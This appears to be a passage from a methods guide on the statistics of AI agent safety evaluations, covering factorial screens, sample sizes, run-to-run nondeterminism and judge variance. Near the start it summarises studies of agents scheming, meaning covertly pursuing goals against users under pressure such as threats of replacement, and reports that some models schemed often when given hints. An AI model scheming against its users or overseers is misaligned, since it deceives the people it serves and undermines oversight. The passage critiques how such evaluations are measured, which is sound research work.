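The choice of outcome can also determine whether an interaction appears. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (Fukui, 2026) studied groups of five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents. The experiment crossed three forms of organisation (a visible leader, a hidden coordinator or no leader) with two sets of instructions (a role description alone or the same description preceded by a long list of ethical principles).

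In the first task, 150 groups (25 for each combination) discussed a scenario in which an automated building system made increasingly abusive demands. Fukui measured the share of private monologue, counted protective and sexual words, and calculated two indexes from these measures. The dissociation index adds monologue and protective words and subtracts sexual words, while the collective pathology index adds monologue and sexual words and subtracts protective words.

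Organisation affected both indexes, but its interaction with the instructions was significant for collective pathology (p = 0.002) and not for dissociation (p = 0.56). Among groups given the ethical principles, dissociation averaged 0.65 with a hidden coordinator, −0.34 with a visible leader and −0.08 with no leader. Among groups with a hidden coordinator, collective pathology averaged 1.94 without the principles and 1.08 with them. Both indexes combine the same three measurements from the same conversations, with two of the signs reversed.

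The non-significant result does not show that the interaction is small. With 25 groups per combination and a standard deviation of about 1, a 95% confidence interval for the interaction (how much the instructions change the gap between hidden and visible leadership) would extend about 0.8 either way, and the gap is only 1.0 with the principles. Fukui's summary table marks the predicted interaction as supported, but the statistic beside it is for the main effect of organisation.

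In the second task, 125 groups reviewed a software specification containing three planted errors. Every group found at least one, and all but three groups found all of them. Two of the 20 groups with a visible leader and no principles overlooked a security flaw, and one of the 20 with a hidden coordinator and no principles overlooked a contradiction. Because every combination scored 100% on finding at least one error, that measure could not show an interaction, though a harder task might. The scoring may also have been too lenient, since it looked for keywords, and all 60 groups that reviewed an error-free specification used at least one of them.

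Fukui concludes that hidden coordination distorts the agents' internal states in ways that tests of their output would miss. The evidence for this is limited because the indexes count words, nobody has systematically checked them against human readings, and the two tasks differ in much more than Fukui measured.

### Scenarios selected because a model schemed

Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *SchemeArena*, built 400 scenarios to test when agents scheme, meaning that they covertly pursue goals at odds with what their users want. Each scenario has four factors:

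| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Long-term goal beyond the immediate task | Absent or present |
| Pressure, such as a threat of replacement | Absent or present |
| Hint about pursuing the goal | None, light or detailed |
| Oversight | None, actions only, or actions and reasoning |

Crossing every level would give 36 combinations, or 14,400 samples for each agent with one sample per scenario in each combination. A hint about pursuing a goal makes little sense without the goal, and removing those cases leaves 24 combinations. Ruan and colleagues designed the factors to be varied separately or together, but they do not say in their description of the factors that they ran a full crossing. Their main findings compare the levels of individual factors across five agents. These comparisons alone do not provide all the interactions that a full factorial would.

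Adding a long-term goal increased scheming the most. The effect of hints depended on the model. Qwen models schemed in nearly every case with a light hint, while OpenAI's o1 and o4-mini reached similar rates only with a detailed one. Oversight had mixed effects that also differed between models.

How the researchers selected scenarios affects all of these rates. They first ran candidate scenarios with a long-term goal and a light hint, using four models, and kept only those in which at least one model schemed. Suppose that models scheme 20% of the time in half of the candidate scenarios and never in the other half, for an average rate of 10%. If each of the four models attempts each scenario once, the filter keeps about 59% of the first half and none of the second, so models scheme in 20% of new samples from the remaining scenarios.

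The filter can also exaggerate differences between levels. If the scheming in this example occurs only when the agent has the long-term goal, adding the goal raises the rate by 10 points across all the candidates but by 20 points among those that pass the filter. Because the goal and the hint were both present during selection, the filter may make them look more important relative to pressure and oversight. *SchemeArena* is useful for finding conditions that can provoke scheming, but its rates do not estimate how often agents would scheme in ordinary use.

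### Industrial evidence and the choice of resolution

Industrial experiments offer a much larger body of evidence. In a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *System regularities in design of experiments and their applications*, Li analysed 113 data sets from published factorial experiments to measure how main effects and interactions typically compare. The related article by Li, Sudarsanam and Frey (2006) is commonly cited for finding that roughly 40% of main effects but only about 11% of two-factor interactions were active, meaning large enough to distinguish from noise.

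If that rate held for the office agent, about two of its 21 two-factor interactions would be active. The 16-configuration design puts these interactions in seven columns of three. Two active interactions chosen at random would share a column one time in ten, so a resolution IV design would usually be enough.

Interactions can be expected to be more common in safety evaluations than in engineering experiments. Engineers often vary a temperature or a concentration over a modest range, where its effect is roughly linear. A change to a prompt or scaffold can remove information that the rest of the system needs, as map-reduce did. Some failures also require both a motive and a tool. When failure rates are near zero, factors whose effects add in log-odds can still interact in percentage points.

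The safety studies may also overstate how common interactions are. Kouzy and colleagues chose their factors because they expected a particular interaction, and a screen of seven loosely related settings might contain none. Gringras found almost no interaction between question format and repeated full answers, and the retrieval study did not confirm its main hypothesis about interactions. Published industrial experiments also have a selection problem, because researchers usually run full factorials on factors they already believe matter. None of these sources gives a reliable estimate of how often interactions occur in deployed agents.

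Resolution IV is therefore a reasonable minimum for a first screen, with resolution V for small sets of factors that the evaluator expects to interact. The model needs different treatment because its interactions with other factors can be larger than those factors' main effects. The evaluator can run the whole fraction on each model instead of assigning two models to the levels of one column. With three models, the office agent's 16 configurations become 48, and the evaluator can compare each factor's effect between models without aliasing the differences with main effects or other two-factor interactions.

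## How many samples a screen needs

The choice of configurations determines which effects a screen can separate. The screen's precision depends mainly on the total number of samples, and an evaluator with a rough idea of the failure rates can estimate in advance how many are needed.

### The standard error of an effect

Suppose a design has R configurations with n samples each, so that N = nR is the total number of samples. If configuration i fails with probability pᵢ and the samples are independent, its observed failure rate has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n. A main effect subtracts the average of half the rates from the average of the other half, so each rate has a weight of 2/R or −2/R. Squaring the weights removes the signs, and the variance of the effect is

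(4/R²) × Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n = 4v/N

where v is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over all the configurations. The standard error is the square root of this, 2√(v/N).

In the eight-configuration fraction, the office agent fails 4% of the time in six configurations and 20% in the other two, so v = 0.75 × 0.0384 + 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.0688. With 100 samples per configuration, the standard error is 2√(0.0688/800), or about 1.9 percentage points, which is small compared with the 8-point effect of the strongly worded goal. With 20 samples per configuration, it is about 4.1 points, and the effect would be statistically significant at the 5% level only about half the time.

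The number of factors does not appear in the formula, because each sample counts towards all seven comparisons. Seven separate experiments, each as precise as the 800-sample screen, would take about 5,600 samples. The protocol *Optimizing cognitive-behavioral therapy for social anxiety disorder* describes a clinical trial that uses the same property. It tests four therapy components in 16 conditions, and every estimate draws on all the participants.

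The derivation also holds for a two-factor interaction, because its column has equal numbers of plus and minus signs. With 800 samples in the 16-configuration design, the estimated interaction between goal and shell also has a standard error of 1.9 points. An interaction is harder to detect than a main effect only if it is smaller. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many samples.

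Software may report the same effect on a different scale. With levels coded as −1 and +1, a regression coefficient is half the main effect, and its standard error is also halved. Rocke, in *Factorial Designs at Two Levels*, fits one industrial data set under three codings. The estimated effect of temperature is 23, 11.5 or 1.15, depending on the coding, but it is 4.54 times its standard error in every case.

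Giving more samples to the configurations with more variable outcomes rarely helps much. Mandal, Yang and Majumdar (2010), in *Optimal Designs for Two-Level Factorial Experiments with Binary Response*, concentrated on two-factor experiments and found that equal numbers of samples per configuration were generally highly efficient. For the office agent, the best unequal split would save about 11% of the samples, but finding it would require knowing the failure rates beforehand.

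### The cost of rare failures

Power is the probability that an experiment detects a real effect of a given size. For 80% power at the 5% level, the effect must be about 2.8 times its standard error. Solving for N gives

N ≈ 31.4 × v/δ²

where δ is the size of the effect, written as a proportion (0.08 for 8 points). The table applies this to the goal's main effect, first with the office agent's usual rates and then with all its rates 10 and 100 times lower.

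| Failure rates | Main effect of the goal | Samples for 80% power | Failures expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% and 20% | 8 points | 340 | 27 |
| 0.4% and 2% | 0.8 points | 3,900 | 31 |
| 0.04% and 0.2% | 0.08 points | 39,000 | 31 |

Making every rate ten times lower divides v by about ten but δ² by a hundred, so the screen needs about ten times as many samples but roughly the same number of failures. When failures are rare, detecting a factor that triples the average rate takes about 30 failures, detecting one that doubles it takes about 70, and detecting one that raises it by half takes about 200. An evaluator can estimate the number of samples needed by dividing the required number of failures by the average rate in a pilot.

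These figures are for one factor at a time. At 80% power for each, the screen would find both the goal and the shell only about two-thirds of the time. Raising the power to 95% for each takes about 560 samples instead of 340, and the screen would then find both about nine-tenths of the time. The extra samples are usually worth collecting, because a factor that a screen wrongly drops may never be tested again.

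Small effects take many samples to detect, even when the outcome is common. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 software tasks. They calculate that, at the typical variability they observed, detecting a 2-point difference between two agents takes about nine runs of the whole benchmark per agent, or 9,000 samples in total.

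The formula relies on a normal approximation, which is unreliable when one side of a comparison has only a few failures. Simulating the planned screen a few thousand times with guessed failure rates gives a better estimate of its power. The formula also leaves out variation between scenarios.

### A screen with no failures

If none of n samples fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 − (α/2)^(1/n), where α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies this limit, the Clopper-Pearson bound, to harmful outputs. The bound is 3.6% for one configuration with no failures in 100 samples, and about 0.5% for the average of eight such configurations. Neither bound applies to the 120 configurations that the fraction leaves out.

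A screen with no failures also limits how large the main effects can be. Each half of a comparison has 400 samples, so its average rate is probably below 0.9%, and the difference between the halves is probably below 0.9 percentage points. But the screen can't rank the factors. If the office agent's rates were 100 times lower, 800 samples would contain no failures 53% of the time, even though the goal would still triple the average rate. Putting the observed rates into the formula would then give v = 0 and a standard error of zero, which can make the analysis look much more certain than it is.

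Specialised methods can measure rates that ordinary sampling misses. Nazeri and colleagues steer a model's text towards harmful continuations, then add up the probabilities that the original model gives to the harmful outputs they find. The total is a lower bound on the true rate, since the search may not find every harmful output. The method needs access to the model's internal calculations and handles one fixed prompt at a time. Lower bounds also can't rank two configurations, because the configuration with the smaller bound may have the higher rate.

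With 1,000 samples, an evaluator has a good chance of detecting a factor that triples the failure rate only if the average rate is at least about 3%. When failures are much rarer, the practical choice is to measure an earlier warning sign, such as the password searches described above, or a graded score. For a graded score, v is the variance of the scores within a configuration. If a judge rates severity from 0 to 10 and the ratings have a standard deviation of 2, detecting a 1-point effect takes about 126 samples. A graded score helps only if it varies across ordinary sessions, because a score that is zero in 999 out of 1,000 sessions has the same problem as a rare failure.

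### What temperature 0 removes

At temperature 0, a model always picks the most probable token, so there is no random draw. The probabilities can still change slightly between runs. Computers round numbers as they add them, so (a + b) + c may differ slightly from a + (b + c). *The Token Not Taken* (2026), drawing on work by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, explains that a server may add the numbers in a different order when it groups a request with different requests from other users. A fixed seed controls the random draws but not this arithmetic. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny change can reverse their order, and an agent that writes one different word may then make a different tool call.

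Agents' results can vary a lot between runs, even at temperature 0. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 attempts from three models in two scaffolds, at temperature 0 and at each model's recommended temperature. In one of the scaffolds, Qwen3-32B solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks across ten runs at temperature 0. Compared with the recommended temperature, temperature 0 did not reduce the spread between runs for any of the six combinations of model and scaffold. It did delay the first difference between two attempts, whose median position moved from the 5th token to the 56th for DeepSWE-preview in the simpler scaffold.

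*WatchPoint* (2026), a study of agents that build web software, in effect repeats the same experiment. Its simulated user gives feedback only after a first attempt has failed, so adding that user cannot affect first attempts. Yet the first attempts at 113 of 980 tasks changed between pass and fail across two runs of one coding model at temperature 0. If a task succeeds with probability p, two attempts disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so half the share of tasks that changed estimates v, here 0.058. This is close to the office agent's v of 0.069, so a screen of this coding model would still have needed many samples at temperature 0.

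Temperature 0 can also change the rate the evaluator wants to measure. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks in the simpler scaffold at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0. A screen meant to inform a deployment should use the deployment's temperature.

A model can repeat its outputs exactly under tight control. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports tests at temperature 0 with a fixed seed and one request at a time, using 80 tasks in which a model makes a series of tool calls. The researchers turned off prefix caching, which lets a server reuse its earlier calculations when a new prompt begins with the same text. Every token then matched between repeated runs in all ten set-ups. With caching on, Qwen2.5-7B on the llama.cpp server produced different outputs from reused and fresh calculations in 37.4% of tasks with 16-bit weights and 82.5% with weights compressed to four bits.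 In a separate test on school maths, some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable net change in accuracy.

If an evaluator makes a model's outputs exactly repeatable, extra samples of the same prompt add no information. A hundred identical transcripts are one observation, but the formula above would count them as a hundred. The evaluator has to vary the scenarios or wordings instead.

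Numerical variation persists at higher temperatures. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that it matters most for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8. In an ordinary screen, it is one more reason repeated samples differ, and v already includes it. It causes bias only if it differs systematically between the levels of a factor, which can happen when the evaluator runs the configurations in a fixed order.

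### Randomised order and blocks

In the eight-configuration table, the agent reads pages from the company's wiki in the first four rows and outside text in the last four. Suppose the evaluator runs the first four rows on Monday and the last four on Tuesday, and overnight the provider updates the model, which raises every failure rate by 5 points. Outside text will then appear to raise the failure rate by 5 points, even though it has no effect.

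*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that providers may silently replace the model behind an unchanged name. It notes that OpenAI supplies a `system_fingerprint` field to help users track changes. Storing this value and the time with every sample takes almost no effort.

Krishnamachari recommends randomisation and blocking to protect against changes during an experiment. Randomisation means shuffling the order of the samples, so that an update affects both levels of each factor about equally. The caching results are another reason to shuffle. With four-bit weights and llama.cpp's default settings, earlier requests left data on the server that affected later ones. The share of tasks whose outputs differed between repeated runs ranged from 20.0% to 28.7% across five random orders.

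Blocking makes the balance exact. The evaluator treats each day as a block and runs 50 samples of every configuration on Monday and 50 on Tuesday, shuffled within each day. The overnight change then adds 2.5 points to the average of every configuration, so it cancels out of every comparison.

Slow agents may not finish all the configurations in a day. The product of the signs of A, B and D in each row can be used to split the 16-configuration design between two days. The eight rows where the product is + (2, 3, 6, 7, 9, 12, 13 and 16) run on one day and the other eight on the other. Of the design's 15 columns, this product column is the only one that contains neither a main effect nor a two-factor interaction. A uniform change between the days therefore affects only the estimate of some three-factor interactions.

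Blocking does not correct for a model update that changes a factor's effect, such as one that makes the model more careful only when it has a shell. If every configuration runs on both days, the evaluator can check for such a change by estimating the effects separately for each day. A clear difference between the two sets of estimates means the screen has measured two different models.

### Settings that are costly to change

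Full randomisation is impractical when a setting is expensive to change. Suppose the evaluator adds an eighth factor, whether the office agent's fine-tuning data include examples of asking for permission. Training a new model for every configuration would cost too much. In a *split-plot design*, the evaluator instead trains a few models and tests each one under a set of configurations of the other factors. The name comes from farming, where researchers applied a treatment such as irrigation to a whole plot and then split the plot between crop varieties.

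Two models trained on the same data can still differ by chance. If their failure rates have a standard deviation of s and there are W models in total, half at each level, the standard error for the training data is

2√(v/N + s²/W)

With 800 samples, an s of 3 points and one model at each level, the standard error is 4.6 points, and no number of samples can reduce it below 4.2. With four models at each level, it falls to 2.8. If the models differ only by a uniform shift, the shell's standard error stays at 1.9 points in both cases, because each model runs with and without the shell and the shift cancels out. The same holds for the interaction between the shell and the training data. A split-plot design therefore gives its least precise estimate for the setting that is hardest to change.

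With only one model at each level, the evaluator cannot estimate s. Treating 400 samples from one trained model as 400 independent tests of the training data is what Krishnamachari calls pseudoreplication, and it can make a chance difference between two training runs look like a firm result. If the company is only choosing between two finished models, it just needs to know which one fails more often, and the evaluator can use the ordinary formula.

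### Working out a budget

Collins, Dziak and Li (2009), in *Design of Experiments with Multiple Independent Variables*, treat the choice between a full and a fractional factorial as a matter of managing resources. The basic cost is

Cost = R × price per configuration + N × price per sample

The required N hardly depends on the design, so a larger design adds only the cost of its extra configurations.

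For an example, suppose each configuration takes two hours to build and check, at $75 an hour, so its price is $150. The agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested used an average of about 426,000 tokens per attempt. At an assumed $2 per million tokens, that is $0.85, and scoring might bring the price of a sample to $1. With $4,000 to spend on the office agent, the options are:

| Design | Cost of configurations | Samples affordable | Standard error | False effect of memory |
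|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-configuration fraction | $1,200 | 2,800 | 1.0 points | +8 points |
| 12-configuration Plackett-Burman | $1,800 | 2,200 | 1.1 points | −2.7 points |
| 16-configuration fraction | $2,400 | 1,600 | 1.3 points | 0 |
| 32-configuration fraction | $4,800 | Over budget | – | – |

The 16-configuration design is the best choice here. Its estimates are 0.3 points less precise than those of the eight-configuration fraction, but it removes a false effect of 8 points. If the failure rates were ten times lower, the same design would cost about $6,300 to reach 80% power. If they were a hundred times lower, it would cost about $41,400, and it would be worth putting a lot of effort into finding a good warning sign.

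When a script can switch every setting, adding a configuration takes almost no work, and a full factorial with a few samples per cell may be the better choice. In *Runtime Burden Allocation for Structured LLM Routing in Agentic Expert Systems*, Zhou and Chan (2026) tested all 48 combinations of four settings on a task that only required a model to direct requests to the right part of a system. They ran 324 requests per combination, for 15,552 results in total. Because the variance of a binary result, p(1 − p), is never more than 0.25, the standard error for a two-level factor in an experiment of that size is at most 0.8 points if the results are independent.

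Turning off caching to get exact repetition can be expensive. *Same Request, Different Answer* cites an evaluation in which caching cut the cost of long agent tasks by 41% to 80%, so turning it off would multiply the bill by 1.7 to 5. A screen compares average rates and doesn't need identical transcripts, so the evaluator can usually keep the deployment's caching settings, shuffle the run order and spend the savings on more samples.

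## Separating variation from scenarios, judges and repeated sampling

The sample-size formula treats all 800 samples in the office agent's eight-configuration screen as independent, but they are not independent if a factor's effect depends on the scenario. For example, a strongly worded goal may have no effect when the agent is asked to book a meeting room but a large effect when it is asked to close a ticket that only an administrator can close. Suppose the goal adds 20 percentage points to the failure rate in two-fifths of all possible scenarios and nothing in the rest. Its main effect is still 8 points, but the effect varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of about 10 points.

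If the screen uses ten scenarios, the number of sensitive ones varies by chance, which alone gives the estimate a standard error of 10/√10, or 3.2 points. Sampling noise contributes the usual 1.9 points for 800 samples, so the combined standard error is √(3.2² + 1.9²) = 3.7 points.

| Scenarios | Total samples | Standard error of the goal's effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 800 | 3.7 points |
| 10 | 8,000 | 3.2 points |
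| 40 | 800 | 2.4 points |
| 100 | 800 | 2.1 points |

Spreading the same 800 samples over 40 scenarios helps far more than collecting 7,200 extra samples. The screen would detect the 8-point effect only about half the time with ten scenarios, but about nine times in ten with 40.

### Fixed and random factors

Whether the 3.2-point floor applies depends on what the evaluator wants to conclude. A factor is *fixed* if the evaluator cares about its particular levels, and *random* if its levels stand for a wider population. *Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies* (Matteucci and Neumann, 2026) ties the distinction to the claim a study makes, since its findings are supposed to generalise to new levels of the random factors. The office agent's shell is fixed, because the evaluator wants to know about that shell. The scenarios are usually random, because the agent will meet other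 tasks. If the ten scenarios were the only tasks the agent would ever do, they would be fixed too, and 8,000 samples would reduce the standard error to 0.6 points.

The same choice gives accuracy two meanings. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as NIST AI 800-3, calls them benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the questions in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is its performance on all the questions that could have been included, of which the benchmark is a sample.

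Evaluators often compute one standard error for both benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, by dividing the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the document, explains that this is valid for generalized accuracy but makes the interval for benchmark accuracy too wide. Differences in difficulty between questions are a source of error only if the benchmark could have contained different questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

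Leaderboards can have the opposite problem. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reanalyses Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on 89 command-line tasks. The benchmark's published intervals include only the variation between reruns of those tasks, and they do not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard. When the intervals also account for the choice of tasks and of the software around the model, they overlap for all 16 pairs.

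A judge is fixed if the company will use that particular model to monitor the office agent. If the judge instead stands in for any competent assessor, the evaluator should count disagreement between judges as error.

### A model with configurations, scenarios, judges and repeats

In a *crossed* design, the agent attempts every scenario in every configuration, and every judge scores the results. Each combination of configuration, scenario and judge is a cell. A standard model writes a score as a sum of terms, with *k* for configuration, *s* for scenario and *j* for judge:

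score = μ + k + s + j + ks + kj + sj + ksj + e

Here μ is the overall average, and the terms with two or three letters are interactions.

| Term | Example for the office agent | Adds error to a factor's effect? |
|---|---|---|
| k | Configurations with the goal and the shell fail more often | No, the screen is measuring this |
| s | One task tempts the agent in every configuration | No |
| j | One judge is stricter than the others | No |
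| ks | The goal matters more in some tasks | Yes |
| kj | One judge objects to any shell command | Yes |
| sj | The judges disagree about one task in every configuration | No |
| ksj | One judge objects to shell commands only in certain tasks | Yes |
| e | Repeated samples in the same cell differ | Yes |

The terms s, j and sj drop out of a factor's effect because both of its levels use the same scenarios and judges. They still affect the absolute failure rate, so an evaluator reporting that rate has to account for them.

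All the judges usually score the same transcripts because agents cost more to run than judges. The last term then splits into variation in what the agent does and variation in how a judge scores it. Adding judges reduces only the second part.

### Estimating the components

The variance of each random term is a *variance component*, and an evaluator can estimate it by subtraction. In the ten-scenario screen, each scenario has 80 samples, so sampling noise alone would give the ten estimated effects of the goal a standard deviation of 5.9 points. If the observed standard deviation is 11.6 points, the variance of the true effects is about 11.6² − 5.9² = 100, so their standard deviation is about 10 points.

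Analysis of variance does the same with *mean squares*, which are sums of squared deviations divided by their degrees of freedom. For a screen with one judge and *n* samples per cell, the mean square within cells estimates the noise, σ²(e). The mean square for the interaction between configuration and scenario estimates σ²(e) + nσ²(ks). Subtracting the first mean square from the second and dividing by *n* gives an estimate of σ²(ks).

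*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) used mean squares to estimate variance components on two chat benchmarks. Five language models answered the questions repeatedly, and the same five judged every answer. The statistical model has components for scenarios, repeated responses to a scenario, judges and a residual. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, the estimated component for repeated responses was zero for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Subtracting mean squares can give a negative variance estimate, which researchers conventionally report as zero.

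Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that stronger models answer more consistently, but the structure of the statistical model could also produce it. The statistical model has no term for judges who disagree about a particular scenario, so that disagreement goes into the residual. But this disagreement affects every response to the scenario equally, so it does not add to the differences between responses. Subtracting the residual therefore removes too much variation and makes the responses look more consistent than they are.

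A *mixed model*, which has both fixed and random terms, estimates all the components together, usually by restricted maximum likelihood (REML). In a balanced design, its estimates match those from mean squares, as *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) points out, if none are negative. A mixed model is the better choice when agents time out and leave some cells short of samples.

For yes-or-no outcomes, evaluators can use a *generalized linear mixed model*, which puts the random terms on the log-odds scale. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fits one to 29,923 results from 54 models and 13 scaffolds. On this scale, the noise in a single result has by convention a variance of π²/3, or about 3.3, whatever the failure rate. The variance components are in squared log-odds, so evaluators can't compare them directly with components in squared percentage points.

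Keller and colleagues used such models on results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. According to NIST, the intervals for generalized accuracy were narrower than those from simpler methods, but the models required more assumptions about the data. The models also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. Two tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems, had average scores of roughly 83%, but results varied more from question to question on the task about reading small tables and more between attempts at the same question on the task about logical fallacies. A screen built on tasks like the table-reading one would gain more from extra scenarios, while a screen built on tasks like the logical fallacies one would gain relatively more from repeats.

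### Why one repeat per cell is not enough

Suppose a screen with one sample per cell finds failures in 12% of its cells. Every cell might fail 12% of the time, or 12% of the cells might always fail and the rest never. The results would look the same, so the evaluator can't separate the noise from the highest-order interaction, which is ks with one judge and ksj with several. A second sample from each cell would separate them, because if some cells always fail, the same cells would fail again.

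In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, models from seven providers each scored the same texts, and on average only 34.4% of the variation in scores came from differences between the texts. One limitation is that the residual mixes random noise with systematic differences in how particular models read particular texts. More repeats would reduce the noise, but only more models or texts would average out the systematic differences.

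Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, collected three scores per cell for this reason. At first, 99.8% of the repeated cells returned an identical copy of the earlier answer, because the service that passed requests to the judge models was storing and reusing their replies. This made the noise appear to be zero. Anand noticed the problem because the logs included an identifier for each response.

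An evaluator who only wants a factor's standard error doesn't need repeats, because the spread of the estimated effects across scenarios already includes both the interaction and the noise. Dividing the standard deviation of 11.6 points by √10 gives the 3.7 points in the table above. Repeats show how much of the spread comes from each source, which helps the evaluator decide whether to add scenarios or repeats next time.

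### The generalizability coefficient

Generalizability theory, which researchers developed for educational testing, expresses reliability as a ratio. The thing being ranked, such as a student or a language model, is the object of measurement. The *generalizability coefficient* is

G = σ²(object) / (σ²(object) + σ²(error))

The error consists of the object's interactions with the random factors, each divided by the number of levels it is averaged over. A G of 1 means that a new set of tests would rank the objects the same way, and a G of 0 means that the ranking reflects only the tests that happened to be chosen.

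Gringras calculated G for the average safety scores in his scaffolding study, with models as the objects and both scaffolds and benchmarks as random. He used five models, four scaffolds and four benchmarks, so the error was

σ²(error) = σ²(model × scaffold)/4 + σ²(model × benchmark)/4 + σ²(remainder)/16

G was 0.251, so about a quarter of the variance between the models' averages would persist with other scaffolds and benchmarks. These persistent differences had an estimated variance of 0.00069, or a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points, which implies an error of about 4.5 points in each model's average.

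The 95% interval for G runs from 0.000 to 0.879. At the lower end, a single safety score gives no reliable information about which model is safer, and at the upper end it ranks the models well. The interval is wide mostly because there are only five models. For five normally distributed values, the 95% interval for the variance runs from about a third of the estimate to eight times the estimate, and taking more samples per model would not narrow it. Gringras concludes that his data don't support using one composite score to decide whether to deploy a model. The interval justifies that conclusion, but it doesn't show that composite scores are unreliable.

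Other choices in the analysis also change the estimate. G was 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, 0.37 in a mixed-effects analysis of all six models, and 0.00 on the data before any results were excluded. All three intervals include zero.

After estimating the variance components, an evaluator can predict the precision of a future study by putting different numbers of levels into the formula. Generalizability theorists call this a *decision study*. Gringras predicts G = 0.51 for eight scaffolds and 12 benchmarks. Most of the predicted improvement comes from the extra benchmarks, because the interaction between model and benchmark accounts for about 59% of the random variance. The estimates of the components are uncertain, so 0.51 is a rough guide at best.

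### Judges in the AILuminate benchmark

Messing's main example is AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons that covers 12 hazard categories. Four models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI, answered 36 of its demonstration prompts. Three of the 144 answers were missing because a model refused, leaving 141 prompt-answer pairs as items. Three judge models rated each item safe or unsafe, with five wordings of the judging instructions and eight repeats. About 94% of the ratings were safe.

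The components divide the variance of the average safety score as follows:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Judge | 43.8% |
| Items within a hazard category | 20.8% |
| Item × judge | 16.7% |
| Wording of the instructions × judge | 12.4% |
| Everything else | 6.3% |

The three terms that involve judges made up 73% of the variation. Wording had almost no effect on average, but its effect differed between judges. Repeats contributed less than 0.5%, because averaging over so many ratings had already removed most of their noise. Before averaging, the noise was about 30 times as large for answers on sex crimes as for specialised advice.

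Messing then used the components to predict the standard error of 360 possible designs and compared it with their cost in calls to the judge models:

| Design | Relative cost | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 141 items, one wording, one judge, one rating | 1 | Baseline |
| Fewer items, more judges | 1 | 9% lower |
| 141 items, three wordings, three judges, one rating | 9 | 49% lower |
| 141 items, five wordings, three judges, eight ratings | 120 | A further 5% reduction |

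Predicted precision improved little beyond about 1,000 calls. The design with nine ratings per item already uses 1,269 calls, and the full factorial uses most of its 16,920 on repeats that add little precision.

The ranking of these designs is more trustworthy than the exact percentages, because a variance estimated from only three judges is extremely uncertain. When Messing left out each judge in turn, the judge-related share stayed between 68% and 83%, so no single judge was responsible for it, though a different set of judges could still give a different share. The results also describe version 1.0 of the benchmark, and MLCommons replaced the panel of judges with a single trained evaluator in version 1.2. MLCommons paid Messing's salary for the work.

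A more basic limitation for screening is that each model in the study answered each prompt only once, so the analysis cannot measure how much the tested model's answers vary between repeated samples. An evaluator who followed the study's advice to skip repeats might run too few samples of an agent whose behaviour changes between sessions.

### Why the shares differ between studies

The 73% looks hard to reconcile with other recent results. Zhu and colleagues attribute more than 94% of the variance of a benchmark score to the choice of judge. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) find that the model under test matters most and the judge least. They tested SimpleAudit, a tool for comparing models in languages and sectors that have no labelled safety benchmark. In SimpleAudit, an auditor model plays a user and probes the model under test, and a judge grades the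 conversation.

| Study | Reported figure | What the figure is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Messing | Judge-related terms, 73% | Variance of an average over 141 items |
| Zhu and colleagues | Judge, over 94% | Variance of an average with one judge and one response per scenario |
| Anand | Model and prompt under test, 4.1–4.5% on two sets of items | Variance of single scores |
| Gautam and colleagues | Target 0.52, auditor 0.28, judge 0.25 | Each factor's variation plus the unexplained variation |

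Averaging accounts for much of the difference. When Qwen 2.5 7B answered MT-Bench, differences between judges made up 22% of the variance of a single score, and differences between questions made up 36%. The average score covers 80 questions but only one judge, so its variance includes an eightieth of the question component and all of the judge component. Judges therefore account for 96% of the average score's variance. Using all five judges would reduce their contribution to zero, because Zhu and colleagues define the correct score as the average of that panel. Messing's standard errors also allow for judges outside the panel.

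The figures from Gautam and colleagues are partial η² values, which measure the variation due to each factor relative to the unexplained variation and exclude variation due to the other factors. They add up to 1.05, so they are not shares of one total.

A factor's share of the variation also depends on which levels researchers include. Half of the target-model conditions in the SimpleAudit study used versions with their ability to refuse removed. Gautam and colleagues included them to check that the tool could tell safe models from unsafe ones, which it could. But such extreme targets also make the target's share larger than it would be among ordinary candidates. Scenarios have no share because every test used the same eight Norwegian scenarios.

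In Messing's analysis of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, the terms involving prompt wording made up 2.7% of the variance with four wordings. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many responses were cut off before the model gave an answer. Including that wording and counting those responses as wrong would have raised the share to 70%. A variance component therefore depends on which levels of a factor (here, the prompt wordings) the evaluator considers acceptable, and evaluators should decide this before estimating it.

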